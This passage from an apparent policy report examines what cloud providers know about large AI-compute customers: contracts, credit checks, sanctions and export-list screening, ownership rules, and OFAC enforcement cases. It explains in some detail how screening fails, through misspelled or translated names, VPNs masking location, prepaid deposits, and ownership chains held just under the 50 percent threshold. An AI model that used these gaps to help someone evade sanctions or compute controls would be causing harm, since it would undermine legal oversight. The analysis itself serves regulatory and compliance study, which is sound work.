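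Published discounts can hint at a customer's work, because customers rarely negotiate a lower price for something they do not plan to use. The later addendum gave Snap discounts on particular services, including Google's Cloud Machine Learning Engine, which customers used to train models, and Google's image-recognition service.

A provider's staff may have to look in several documents for such details. Google's contract with the blockchain company Block.one consists of general terms, schedules for particular services and separate order forms. Someone who reads only the general terms will miss most of the facts specific to Block.one.

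The filed contracts also come from an unrepresentative group of customers. Only companies that sell securities to the public have to file them, and those companies already publish their directors, accounts and largest shareholders. The gaps in Snap's paperwork therefore did little harm. Private companies are harder to investigate, and their cloud contracts almost never become public. The same gaps would be more serious if Google used the form for a private company with unknown backers, and nothing on the form suggests that Google reserved it for well-known customers.

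### What a provider learns when it has money at risk

A provider has a stronger reason to investigate a customer whose failure would cost it a lot of money. Pinterest, for example, plans to spend $4 billion through 2031 under its 2026 agreement with AWS, or roughly $700 million a year if the spending is spread evenly. Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented AWS, says Pinterest will train and run models on Nvidia chips and on Trainium, AWS's own AI chip. Pinterest will also use Graviton, AWS's general-purpose processor, and AWS's equipment will support visual search and other features.

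AWS needs these details to put the right chips in the right data centers. They are also relevant to what the customer says it will do and what kind of work it runs. Pinterest had no obvious reason to mislead AWS about them, since the wrong chips would have been useless to it. But a customer that wanted to hide a large training run could order suitable chips and say they were for something else.

AWS had taken a financial risk on Pinterest before, relying on a loss-making company to keep growing. CRN reported that Pinterest had committed to spend $750 million with AWS over six years, and that in 2018 it had revenue of $755.9 million and a net loss of $63 million. The agreement also required Pinterest to keep a "substantial majority" of its monthly use of certain services on AWS, so AWS had some idea of how much Pinterest was renting from competitors, even though it could not see those competitors'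 bills.

Google's contract with Snap gave it a limited view of Snap's finances. If Snap's revenue fell by more than an undisclosed percentage, Snap could ask once for a lower minimum spend. Google would then have judged the fall from Snap's published revenue or, if Snap was still private, from its audited accounts. The clause gave Google no right to see the accounts unless Snap made that request, and the revenue figure would not have shown who had invested in the company.

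Commercial risk therefore leads providers to ask mainly whether the customer will keep paying and how many machines it will need. They can learn a great deal about both, but they have much less reason to ask who is behind the customer as long as the bills are paid.

### The credit check behind an invoice

AWS's standard terms give customers billed by invoice 30 days to pay. A customer that uses $20 million of computing a month may owe about $40 million when its first invoice falls due, because it keeps using the machines during those 30 days. The provider checks the customer's credit before taking that risk.

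Microsoft publishes the most detail about how this works. In Microsoft's *Pay for your Azure subscription by wire transfer*, the company lists what applicants must send:

- the company's registered name and address, website, country and tax number
- the year the company started, and any earlier business with Microsoft
- a contact in the finance department, with a telephone number and email address
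- a document showing the name and address, such as a certificate of incorporation or a tax certificate
- the reason for wanting to pay by wire transfer instead of by card

Microsoft requires applicants to have been customers for at least six months, have no unpaid bills and spend more than a minimum that varies by location. It does a "baseline verification" and then an automated credit check. If the automated check does not give an immediate answer, staff review the application, which can take up to seven business days. Microsoft says it commonly refuses applicants because their accounts are too new or they have unpaid bills, and it does not mention ownership or funding among the common reasons.

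The certificate of incorporation is better evidence of who the customer is than a name on a form, but it isn't conclusive, because the applicant supplies the copy and a forger could alter it. Microsoft would need to compare it with the company register or a credit report before the details counted as held and checked. Microsoft doesn't say in its instructions whether staff do this routinely.

At least until recently, some applicants could get approval with less. In a May 2024 version of the instructions, Microsoft told customers who had received automatic approval to enter their company name and save it. Microsoft may have matched the account to a real company before then, but the instructions do not mention such a check.

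Google asks for less. On its *Apply for an Invoiced Billing Account* form, applicants enter their registered name, address and billing contacts. The name must exactly match the one on their billing account. The tax number is optional, and so is the number that Dun & Bradstreet, a large credit agency, gives to each company in its files. Google does not require registration documents from every applicant, but it strongly recommends them for North American customers that are tax-exempt or have recently changed their name or address. It does not ask about directors or investors.

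Google requires applicants to have been registered businesses for at least a year and to expect to spend at least $40,000 a year, according to its current billing documentation. The one-year rule keeps out new companies, but it would not stop the buyers founded after October 2022 that worried Commerce in its 2025 guidance, because such a company could now be four years old.

### What the public documents leave out

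These published rules are for customers much smaller than the ones that due diligence proposals target. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting the roughly 760 H100 chips needed to reach the November 2026 rule's threshold would cost about $20 million a year, or 500 times Google's minimum for an invoice. A customer of that size would normally sign up through a Microsoft representative, and Microsoft tells such customers that they already pay by wire transfer and can skip the application.

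Customers that skip the application may still face a credit check, probably a more thorough one than an automated system would run, because the finance department has tens of millions of dollars at stake. Neither Microsoft nor Google publishes what its staff request from their largest customers, and AWS discloses even less. It tells customers who want invoices to contact support and "provide the necessary information", without saying what that is.

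Little is public about the credit agencies' role either. A typical agency report on a company gives its registered details, how promptly it has paid other suppliers, any court judgments against it and a score for the risk that it will pay late. Reports on British companies usually also list the directors, because the agency can copy their names from the public register. Google's optional field for a Dun & Bradstreet number suggests that it uses such reports, but Google does not say which ones it buys or what it keeps. Heim and colleagues found from providers' privacy policies and other sources that providers exchange records with other companies to reduce credit risk. This shows that providers receive outside data, but not that every large customer's file contains a full report.

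The same research found that providers collect bank details, tax numbers and government-issued identity documents. Heim and colleagues also warned that customers could falsify much of the information they supply. Their list covers what providers may collect from any customer, so a large customer's file may not contain an identity document for every senior manager.

### Why a good credit record does not explain the money

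A credit check estimates how likely a customer is to fail to pay and how much the provider would then lose. A provider can estimate both, and approve tens of millions of dollars of credit, without learning who financed the customer.

Microsoft may ask a customer for audited accounts if the amount involved requires a credit check. If it receives no financial information, or the information is too weak to support the credit the customer wants, it may ask for a security deposit or a standby letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not). A customer that does not disclose its finances can therefore still get an invoice account if it provides enough security.

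A hypothetical company in Singapore has raised $300 million from an investment fund that does not disclose its investors, and wants to rent $60 million of computing. The company declines to share its financial statements and instead pays a $20 million deposit from a well-known bank. The provider faces little risk of losing money, so its finance team approves the account. Egan and Heim would see the company as a possible high-risk customer, because the source of its capital is unclear.

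A customer can also fail a credit check when its source of funds is public knowledge. For example, the provider's finance team may refuse credit to an AI developer with well-known investors because the developer is losing so much money and its investors have not promised to pay its bills.

Audited accounts would show how much of a company's money came from sales, loans and shareholders, and the notes may identify a parent company or a major lender. But the accounts would not normally identify the investors in a fund that bought the company's shares.

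A provider has much less commercial reason to investigate a customer that prepays, because it isn't lending anything. AWS (2025) extended its Advance Pay service to European customers in April 2025. Customers deposit money in their accounts, and AWS uses it to pay their invoices as they fall due. According to AWS's *Using Advance Pay*, customers make these deposits in US dollars, by wire transfer or from a US bank account. A customer that wanted to avoid questions could deposit $20 million this way and might face less scrutiny than one asking for 30 days to pay.

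This is an inference from the incentives, not something AWS has said. AWS may well limit large deposits or look into unusual ones, since fraudsters also prepay. The customer's bank should have checked who owns the account before sending the money. But the provider sees only the transfer, not the results of the bank's checks, so it cannot show those results to a regulator.

### The marks for identity, managers and funds

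The marks below are for a large customer that signed directly with a hyperscaler and pays by invoice. The provider's finance team has probably compared the customer's name and registered address with a credit report, so both count as held and checked. If the customer prepaid, they may be held but unchecked. A provider that cannot produce the report or a record of a search should mark both as held but unchecked.

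Tax law also gives providers a reason to record a customer's location and, in some countries, its tax number. AWS chooses which of its subsidiaries signs the contract based on the customer's location and, in Taiwan, also on whether the customer has supplied its business number and pays by invoice (AWS, 2026). Providers will often have a tax or business number for foreign customers but may not have one for an American customer, as Snap's form showed.

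The provider's information is weakest on directors and managers. It knows who signed the contract and who receives the invoices, but only because the customer supplied the names. A list of directors in a credit report would count as held and checked. Even then, the provider would lack personal details such as nationality and home address, because it has no ordinary business reason to collect them for a customer's board members.

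Source of funds needs separate marks for payment and capital. A provider that receives a wire transfer normally sees the account holder's name as given by the sending bank, which is enough to mark payment as "held and checked". Staff can compare that name with the contract to see whether someone else is paying the bills. Providers usually have no record of where the customer's capital came from, which is the information Egan and Heim wanted.

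Most of these records can go years without an update. After its first five years, Snap's contract with Google renewed automatically for 12 months at a time unless one side gave notice, so renewal required no new form. None of the three providers publishes a timetable for repeating credit checks on large customers, so a reviewer should use the date in the file rather than assume yearly checks.

| Item and fact | Mark | When the provider refreshes it |
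|---|---|---|
| 1. Registered name and address | Held and checked if there is a credit report or register search, otherwise held but unchecked | At signing, and at a credit review or reported name change |
| 1. Registration or tax number | Held but unchecked, and missing for some American customers | At signing, or when tax details change |
| 1. Date of incorporation | Held but unchecked if the customer gave it, held and checked if a credit report confirms it, otherwise missing | At application or credit review |
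| 1. Proof of incorporation | Held but unchecked if the customer sent a copy, otherwise missing | Usually once |
| 1. Articles of association | Missing | Never |
| 1. Email address and telephone number | Held but unchecked | When the customer changes them |
| 2. Signatory and business contacts | Held but unchecked | At signing or amendment, and when the customer reports a change |
| 2. Full list of directors and senior managers | Missing, unless a credit report includes it | At credit review, if at all |
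| 2. Managers' nationality, date of birth, home address and identity number | Missing | Never |
| 4. Means of payment and name of payer | Held and checked | With every payment |
| 4. Whether someone other than the customer pays | Can be worked out | Whenever staff compare the payer with the contract |
| 4. Origin of the customer's capital | Missing | Never, unless finance asks for accounts that happen to show it |

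## Sanctions and export-list screening: what is checked and how it fails

A provider can approve $60 million of credit without learning who is behind a customer, but somebody will almost certainly have checked the customer's name against the US government's sanctions lists. American companies may not do business with the people and firms on those lists, or with anyone in an embargoed place, whatever they are selling. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces these sanctions. *Sanctions The US Perspective* (2024), by the law firm Willkie, explains that OFAC can impose a civil fine without proving fault or intent, a standard called strict liability. To win a criminal case, prosecutors must show that the company broke the law willfully.

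No rule prescribes how a company must screen its customers, and OFAC says its regulations "do not explicitly require any specific screening regime". In principle, a provider could screen nobody and stay within the law, as long as no listed customer signed up. A company with millions of customers can't count on that, so large providers screen even though no KYC rule requires it.

The risk extends beyond banks and exporters. In February 2026 IMG Academy, a school, agreed to pay $1.72 million over apparent violations of counternarcotics sanctions, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *OFAC Enforcement Update*. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* notes that not knowing the rules is no defense, although OFAC may consider a company's inexperience when it decides how to respond.

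### What the lists mean for a cloud provider

The Treasury's main list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). Without a license or an exemption, an American provider cannot rent even one server to a listed company. It must also freeze any of the company's property that it holds. Suppose a customer deposits $20 million in advance and the Treasury lists it a month later. The provider can neither keep serving the customer nor refund the money. Under guidance that OFAC updated on 9 September 2026, the provider should move the deposit to a separate interest-bearing account at a US bank. It must also report the freeze within 10 business days. If a customer is in an embargoed place but no listed party is involved, there is normally nothing to freeze, and the provider refuses the business and reports the refusal.

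The embargoed places are now mainly Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies. Syria was one of them, but by February 2026 OFAC (2026) referred to its Syria sanctions in the past tense. China is under only an arms embargo, so sanctions law does not stop an American provider from serving an ordinary business in Shanghai.

American companies may deal with a firm on Commerce's Entity List, although Commerce treats every such transaction as a red flag, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025). They need a license to send the firm certain goods, software or technology. Renting out a computer sends the customer none of these, so BIS (2009) left cloud rentals outside its export rules. BIS also said that providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

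Under the 2009 opinion, a provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals would still be exporting them. It would also need a license if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile programs, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

Members of Congress have tried to close the gap between the rules for exporting chips and those for renting them out. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a bill that would let Commerce regulate remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and in March it was in a Senate committee. The November rule instead controls exports of chips to the data centers that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable",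 so the legality of past rentals may still be in dispute.

The new rule's headquarters test does not depend on whether a firm is listed. It covers a Chinese startup that no government has listed, but not a firm on the Entity List whose headquarters and parent are in Dubai.

Hyperscalers have to follow European lists too. AWS's European customers, for example, generally sign with its Luxembourg subsidiary, which must follow EU law. The EU and the UK both require companies to freeze a listed party's assets and forbid them to make money or "economic resources" available to it. Computing that a listed company could use to earn money probably counts as an economic resource. EU law protects a company from liability if it had no reasonable cause to suspect it was breaking the rules. Since June 2022, the UK has been able to fine companies without proving that they knew or suspected they were breaking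 the rules.

| List | Who keeps it | What an entry means for a provider renting out computing |
|---|---|---|
| SDN List | US Treasury | No service without a license or exemption, and the provider must freeze the party's property |
| Entity List | US Commerce Department | A red flag, but renting has not in itself needed a license |
| Denied Persons List | US Commerce Department | The party has lost its export privileges, so the provider must not take part in exports that break the order |
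| Military End-User List | US Commerce Department | Certain exports to the party need a license |
| Unverified List | US Commerce Department | Officials could not complete a check on the party, so an exporter must resolve the red flag first |
| EU sanctions list | European Union | The provider must freeze assets and supply no money or economic resources |
| UK Sanctions List | UK government | Much the same as the EU list |

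### Comparing the names

The big providers publish little about how they screen cloud customers, so the best evidence comes from OFAC's guidance and its settlements with other businesses.

Screening compares a customer's details with entries on a sanctions list. An entry may contain full and former names, aliases, nationality, passport and tax numbers, a date and place of birth, a business registration number and known addresses. The provider has less information, only the few details in the contract and credit file. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) notes that in sanctions screening "a name might be all you've got".

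Screening software looks for approximate matches because people misspell names and transliterate them in different ways, so exact comparison would miss too much. OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* names two of the several methods its free search tool uses, Jaro-Winkler and Soundex. Jaro-Winkler counts the letters two names share in roughly the same positions, and gives extra credit if the names begin alike. Soundex reduces a word to its first letter and a code for the consonants after it.

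The methods can miss a simple misspelling, such as "Krimea" for "Crimea". Five of the six letters match in the same order, so the Jaro-Winkler score is the average of 5/6, 5/6 and 1, or about 89 out of 100, with no bonus for a shared prefix because the first letters differ. Standard Soundex codes the words as C650 and K650, which do not match even though the words sound identical. A company that reviewed Jaro-Winkler scores of 85 or more would catch the misspelling, but would miss it if it reviewed only scores of 90 or more.

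OFAC (2014) does not recommend a threshold and leaves each company to choose one based on its own risks. A lower threshold catches more misspellings but produces more false alarms. OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) notes that the tool applies approximate matching only to the name field. A misspelled city in an address therefore needs another check.

Translated names are even harder to match. Suppose a company listed under its romanized Chinese name, Xinghai Keji, signs its cloud contract under the literal English translation, Star Sea Technology. No reasonable similarity threshold would connect the two names, because their spellings have so little in common. Screening would find the match only if the list included the English name as an alias, or if the provider also had the name in Chinese characters and software that could search for them.

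### Reviewing a possible match

When the software finds a close enough name, it creates an alert for a compliance employee. Under OFAC's guidance, the employee first checks which list the alert refers to, because screening products often combine OFAC's lists with others, such as the Entity List and the FBI's most-wanted list. The employee then compares the whole entry with everything the provider knows about the customer. If only a surname matches, or the birth date and nationality differ, the alert is probably false. If a company's name and location both match, the alert may well be real. The employee may have to ask the customer for more information, such as its registration documents.

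Commerce wants exporters to be stricter about addresses. Its FAQs treat "123 Queens Road East" and "123 Queens Street East" in the same Hong Kong building as a match, along with "Suite 3, 4/F" and "Room 03, 4th Floor". Commerce says exporters should treat two addresses as the same if they cannot confidently tell them apart. It also considers a shared address a red flag by itself, because a new company may be a listed firm under another name. OFAC, however, warns that many unrelated businesses can share one address, so an address alone may not be enough.

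OFAC also wants companies to record how they investigated a possible match and what they relied on to decide. This record is the most useful part of the process for anyone assessing a provider's customer file. A dated note saying that the customer's registration number differs from the listed company's is much stronger evidence that somebody checked than "Cleared" with no explanation.

A customer that passed in March may be on a list by June, so a provider has to screen again whenever a government changes a list or a customer changes its details. Many companies keep a "false hit list" of names that staff have already cleared, and some software suppresses further alerts on those names. Winston & Strawn (2015) discussed OFAC guidance on this practice, which becomes dangerous when sanctions change and a cleared name becomes a true match, because staff won't review the name again if the software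 keeps suppressing the alert.

### Blocking by location

Embargoes on countries and regions require a different check, because a person in Iran may not be on any list. Companies check the country a customer gives and use databases to match the IP address of each connection to an approximate location. They refuse connections from embargoed places. The databases need constant updating, and a user can get around the check with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the connection appear to come from another country.

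OFAC expects companies to use location data they already have. In 2021 the payments company Payoneer agreed to pay $1.38 million over 2,220 transactions for parties in sanctioned places. Morrison Foerster's *OFAC Year-in-Review 2021 Part II* reports that billing, shipping and IP addresses had given Payoneer reason to know where its users were. OFAC made a similar complaint about daVinci Payments, which had IP addresses and email suffixes pointing to sanctioned places but did not use them in its controls, according to JD Supra's *daVinci Payments Settlement with OFAC*. A cloud provider that logs connections from Iran and ignores them could face the same criticism.

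TradeStation, an online broker in Florida, used several layers of controls to block users by location. In 2021, an employee switched off one layer for a software update and accidentally left it off for about a year, according to Paul Hastings' *OFAC Settlement Highlights Importance of Testing and Auditing Sanctions Compliance Controls*. Together with a second failure, this let users in Iran, Syria and Crimea make trades worth about $4.4 million. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) lists 481 apparent violations and a settlement of $1,110,661.

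TradeStation might have noticed sooner if it had kept testing. It had a tool that imitated connections from sanctioned places, but stopped using it in 2021 because the tool seemed not to work. Willkie (2026) reports that the company's internet and cloud providers had been blocking the test connections before they arrived. Some cloud providers evidently do filter such traffic, but Willkie describes this blocking as inadvertent, so it is weak evidence that they were screening for sanctions.

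For high-compute customers, a bigger problem is that sanctions blocking covers the wrong places. A provider must block an engineer logging in from Tehran, but sanctions law gives it no general reason to block, or even notice, one logging in from Beijing.

### Amazon's 2020 settlement

On 8 July 2020 Amazon agreed to pay $134,523 to settle apparent violations of several sanctions programs. According to the official notice, OFAC (2020), Amazon accepted orders between November 2011 and October 2018 from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from people at the embassies and other missions of sanctioned countries, and from people on the SDN List. The sales came to about $269,000.

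Amazon had automated screening throughout, but the system did not analyze all the relevant data. It missed orders addressed to "Yalta, Krimea" because it recognized neither the city nor the spelling. It did not flag deliveries to Iranian embassies in other countries, including personal security products for the embassies in Tokyo and Brussels. Several hundred times, it missed the names and addresses of listed people even though the customer had spelled them correctly. An exact comparison should have caught those, so part of the system was either not checking the right fields or not working.

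Late reporting was another failure. OFAC had issued a general license that let companies wind down business in Crimea in early 2015, provided they reported the transactions. Amazon reported 245 on time but another 362 long after the deadline, so it lost the license's protection for the late ones.

The maximum legal penalty was just over $1 billion. OFAC reduced it to half the value of the transactions because Amazon had reported itself and the case was not egregious. Because the penalty was calculated from the value of the sales, its small size mostly reflects how little the orders were worth and is a poor measure of how badly the screening failed.

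OFAC described the business as "consumer and retail goods and services" sold through Amazon's websites, and its notice did not mention AWS or cloud computing. FreightWaves' *Feds fine Amazon for selling to sanctioned countries* reported that the sales included books, music and groceries. The case therefore does not show that AWS served listed customers or used the same software. The fixes Amazon promised, including more compliance staff, custom screening lists and better IP blocking, were also partly specific to its retail business. The case is still a reason for caution about cloud screening, because a very large and technically capable company had screening in place for years and missed correctly spelled names.

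### Cases against software companies

Apple paid $466,912 to settle with OFAC for hosting and selling apps between 2015 and 2017 from SIS, a Slovenian software company on the SDN List, Compliance Week reported. This case is closer to cloud computing than OFAC's penalties over retail orders, because SIS was a business that relied on Apple's platform to reach its own customers.

In December 2025 Exodus, an American company that makes software for holding cryptocurrency, settled a sanctions case for $3.1 million. According to DLA Piper (2026), Exodus gave its users access to other companies' exchanges and earned a fee when they traded, but did not process the trades itself. A cloud provider would be unwise to assume it is safe because someone else's software handles the prohibited transactions.

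Microsoft's settlement of about $3 million in 2023 also covered software and services, and it mainly illustrates the problem of customers behind resellers. None of these cases was about renting AI chips to a listed company. The public record does not show whether the providers' screening has worked for their largest accounts, nobody has found the failures, or OFAC has dealt with them privately.

### How many alarms are false

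Screening is hard to tune. Suppose, hypothetically, that a provider has two million business customers and ten of them are on a sanctions list. With a loose threshold, the software flags 20,000 customers (1 percent) and catches nine of the ten. With a strict threshold, it flags 4,000 (0.2 percent) and catches seven. If each review takes ten minutes, staff would spend about 3,300 hours on reviews with the loose threshold and about 670 with the strict one.

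| Setting | Alerts | True matches | Share of alerts that are true | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20,000 | 9 | About 1 in 2,200 | 3,333 hours |
| Strict | 4,000 | 7 | About 1 in 570 | 667 hours |

The loose setting takes about two employees a full year and turns up two more listed customers. It may catch fewer in practice, because a reviewer who has dismissed two thousand alerts in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too. New listings also create more alerts after this first pass. If the Treasury adds 100 names in one day and each resembles five customers, staff have another 500 alerts to review.

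The loose setting is far more manageable for high-compute customers. If the provider has 500 of them and screens four names for each, the loose setting produces about 20 alerts. One employee could spend half a day on each alert and finish in two weeks. A provider therefore has no good reason to use the same threshold for its largest customers as for everyone else, although a single system set up for the whole customer base may do so.

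### What a clean result proves

A clean result shows that, on a given date, the name and address the customer supplied did not closely resemble any entry on the lists searched. In the example above, one in 200,000 customers was on a list before screening, compared with about one in two million of those that passed the loose setting. Screening reduces a risk that was already tiny for the average customer, and the provider learns almost nothing else about the company from it.

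A provider that screens a customer and finds no match still doesn't know who the customer is. An invented company name will usually pass, as will a real company formed last month, because no government has listed either. Governments list a firm after they find out about it, so a front company is most likely to pass while it is new and useful.

A screening result also doesn't predict what the customer will do with the chips. Most Chinese AI developers are on no sanctions list, and a provider could screen one correctly every day while renting it enough computing to need a license under the November rule. A company can also be off-limits because of who owns it, even if the company itself isn't listed, but the provider needs the owners' names to screen for that.

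### The marks for list status and location

A customer's list status can be rated no higher than the name used to screen it. If the provider checked a company's name against a register before screening it against the sanctions lists, the company's list status is held and checked. If the name came only from the customer, the status is held but unchecked, however good the screening software. The provider should also be able to produce a dated result that names the lists it searched. It is especially important to confirm that these include the Entity List, because a provider that rents out computing without exporting anything has had less legal reason to screen against it.

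The provider measures the IP address of a connection directly, so it holds and has checked that address. It infers the customer's physical location from the address, and a VPN can make that inference wrong by a continent. Providers have security and billing reasons to log connections, but they can use the logs only until someone deletes them.

| Item and fact | Mark | When the provider refreshes it |
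|---|---|---|
| 5. Whether the customer is on the SDN List | Held and checked if the name is verified and there is a dated result, held but unchecked if the name is not verified | When a list or the customer's details change, if the provider rescreens |
| 5. Whether the customer is on the Entity List | The same if the provider's software includes that list, otherwise missing | As above |
| 5. Whether directors and owners are on a list | Missing, unless the provider has their names and screens them | Only when it learns a new name |
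| 5. Whether the customer is from a high-risk country | Can be worked out from the address in the contract | When the country list or the address changes |
| 6. IP addresses and times of access | Held and checked while the logs exist | Continuously |
| 6. Country from which people log in | Can be worked out, but unreliable if they use a VPN | Continuously, if the location database is current |
| 6. Large data flows to or from a country of concern | Can probably be worked out from network records | Whenever staff run the analysis |

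## Owners, resellers and end users behind the contract

A provider can screen a customer's owners only if it knows their names, but a cloud contract normally names only the company that signed it. The actual user of the computing may also be a different party, such as a reseller's client or a sister company. The provider has to trace shareholdings up from the signatory to find its owners, and contracts and accounts down from it to find the users. A thorough search for one may reveal nothing about the other.

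### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

Sanctions law is the main long-standing reason for a cloud provider to care who owns its customers. Under the 50 percent rule of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), a company is off-limits if sanctioned people or firms together own half of it or more, even if the company itself isn't on a sanctions list. According to the law firm Davis Polk, OFAC published the rule in August 2014 but had read the law this way since at least 2008.

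The rule also covers ownership through other companies, but OFAC counts an indirect stake only if sanctioned parties own at least half of the company in between, and it does not multiply the percentages. This can give odd results, as two hypothetical chains show. In each, a sanctioned investor owns part of a holding company, which owns part of an operating company, which owns part of the customer.

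| | Investor's share of the holding company | Holding company's share of the operating company | Operating company's share of the customer | Investor's share of the customer if multiplied | Is the customer off-limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | Yes |
| Chain B | 49% | 100% | 100% | 49% | No |

In chain A the investor owns half of the holding company, so the holding company and the two companies below it are off-limits. In chain B the investor owns 49 percent of the holding company, so neither the holding company nor the customer is off-limits, even though the investor has almost half of the economic interest in the customer. If a second sanctioned person bought 1 percent of the holding company, the two stakes would add up to 50 percent and the customer would become off-limits that day.

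A provider therefore needs current shareholdings at every level to apply the rule. The customer's name would pass screening in both chains.

Until recently, control without ownership did not trigger the rule. In March 2026 OFAC issued guidance on "sham transactions", in which a sanctioned person appears to give up property but keeps an interest in it. Warning signs include a sale on terms that make no commercial sense, a transfer to a relative or close associate, and a transfer made around the time the sanctions were imposed. Davis Polk argues that the guidance makes the distinction between ownership and control less clear. The firm also cites earlier cases in which OFAC penalized companies over a trust that a sanctioned person could direct but did not own half of.

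OFAC hasn't withdrawn the 50 percent rule, so ownership percentages are still the place to start. But if a sanctioned person used to own part of a customer, the provider now also needs to know who bought the stake, when and on what terms. A current list of shareholders would not show any of that.

### Commerce's version, currently suspended

For most of its history, the Entity List had no ownership test. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that restrictions on a listed firm also covered its branches in the same country, but not a separately incorporated subsidiary unless Commerce listed it separately. A listed firm could set up a new company and keep buying through it until officials noticed.

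The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. BIS applied the same test to the Military End-User List and to some parties on the SDN List. Exporters had to find out who owned the other parties to a sale. If an exporter knew that a listed firm owned part of a buyer but could not establish how much, it had to resolve the question, find an applicable exception or apply for a license. A significant minority stake or a shared board member counted as a red flag.

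The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS (2025) suspended it that November for one year, until 9 November 2026, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027. For now, a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed firm is again outside the restrictions unless Commerce has listed it by name. The ownership test will return in January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension.

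The Affiliates Rule applies to exports, so it would not by itself stop a provider from renting chips to such a subsidiary. It would matter much more under Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, which could accompany new export rules restricting large amounts of computing for firms on the Entity List. A listed firm could still rent through a subsidiary unless the rules included an ownership test, which would require providers to know the owners of every large foreign customer.

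BIS thought companies would adapt fairly easily because they should already be analyzing ownership to comply with the Treasury's rule. It conceded that checking ownership takes longer than searching a list of names, especially when a firm is privately held, and pointed to vendors that sell ownership analysis. A provider that subscribes to one of these services may get an alert when a sanctioned party is known to own half of a customer. If it gets no alert, it has no record of the owners.

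### What banks ask about owners

Under a Treasury rule adopted in 2016, a bank opening an account for a company must identify each person who owns at least 25 percent of it, plus one person who runs it. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it can normally take the customer's word that they are the owners. Companies listed on the main American stock exchanges are exempt because they already publish this information.

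A bank's ownership form can also miss an owner who matters for sanctions. In chain A, a bank that multiplied the stakes would put the investor at 12.5 percent and might not record the name. Banks must also obey the 50 percent rule, so a careful bank would look further, though the form alone would not require it.

On 17 November 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed three changes to the rule, which WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes:

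- Banks would not have to collect the owners' details again each time an existing customer opened another account. FinCEN already allows this under a temporary order, and the proposal would make it part of the rule.
- Banks could explicitly ask for more information about immigration status and permission to work if other risk factors justified it.
- Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number.

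Comments on the proposed changes are due by 19 January 2027. None of the changes would bring cloud providers under the rule. WilmerHale welcomes the first change because customers find it annoying to give the same details repeatedly and banks gain little from asking. But under that change, a bank's record of a company's owners may date from when the company opened its first account, unless something prompts the bank to update it.

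The United States also tried to build a central register of company owners. A 2021 law required most small and private companies to report their owners to FinCEN, starting in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies, so only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report. Sanneh (2026) writes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the administration has eliminated most US ownership reporting. Cloud providers lost little directly, because the register was never public and they had no right to search it. But if a new rule made providers report their customers' owners, the government would have much less to compare those reports with.

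The four American tests require different facts about the same customer.

| Test | What a company has to find out | Who has to apply it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Whether sanctioned parties own at least half, checked at each link | Every American company |
| Commerce's Affiliates Rule | Whether firms on certain lists own at least half | Nobody while it is suspended |
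| Bank due diligence rule | Which people own at least 25 percent, and who runs the company | Banks and some other financial firms |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | Companies covered by the new chip controls |

A provider that knew a customer's ultimate parent was in Toronto could answer the headquarters test, but it would still be unable to rule out a sanctioned shareholder.

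### Does the provider have the owners' names?

Egan and Heim expected owner information to be easy to get because companies already give it to their banks. This is probably right for an ordinary American startup. Its lawyers keep a list of shareholders, and it has already filled in a bank's form, so it could send the same details to a cloud provider in an afternoon.

But the bank does not pass the form on to the cloud provider, and Microsoft and Google don't ask customers to name their owners on the published applications for invoice accounts. The provider would still have to request those details.

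Egan and Heim's expectation is also too optimistic for the customers that worry governments most. A company whose largest shareholder is an offshore fund may not know who invested in the fund. A foreign company's bank, following its own country's rules, may have asked different questions.

The best routine source on who owns a customer is probably the credit file. Large credit agencies sell reports that link a company to its parent and sometimes to the company at the top of the group. Finance departments want this information because a parent may guarantee its subsidiary's debts. They have less reason to identify the individuals behind the group, so the ownership information usually stops at a company or a fund.

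A customer's main owners are much easier to identify if it is listed on a stock market. Investors who acquire more than 5 percent of a listed American company's voting shares generally have to disclose it, and the company names its largest holders every year. Google's order form for Snap had no field for owners, but anyone can look up Snap's filings for free in a few minutes and see that its two founders control most of the votes.

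How much the public can learn about a private company's owners depends on the country. In Britain, anyone can use Companies House to look up the people who have declared that they own more than 25 percent of a company. Most American states publish nothing comparable. For the hypothetical Singapore company with $300 million from an undisclosed group of investors, the local register should name the investors' fund as a shareholder. If the fund is registered somewhere that keeps ownership secret, the provider will need the customer's help to find out who owns it.

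A parent company's stock exchange listing also helps only if the provider connects the customer to the parent. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong and is easy to identify as a Chinese company. But one of its subsidiaries is called Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited, and a sales employee who saw that name on an order form would have no reason to think of Alibaba.

### Microsoft's missing end customers

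The best public evidence on end users comes from two settlements that Microsoft reached with the US government on 6 April 2023. Microsoft agreed to pay the Treasury $2.98 million over 1,339 apparent sanctions violations between 2012 and 2019. Commerce imposed a $624,013 penalty for related export violations but credited part of it against the Treasury settlement, so the total was about $3.3 million.

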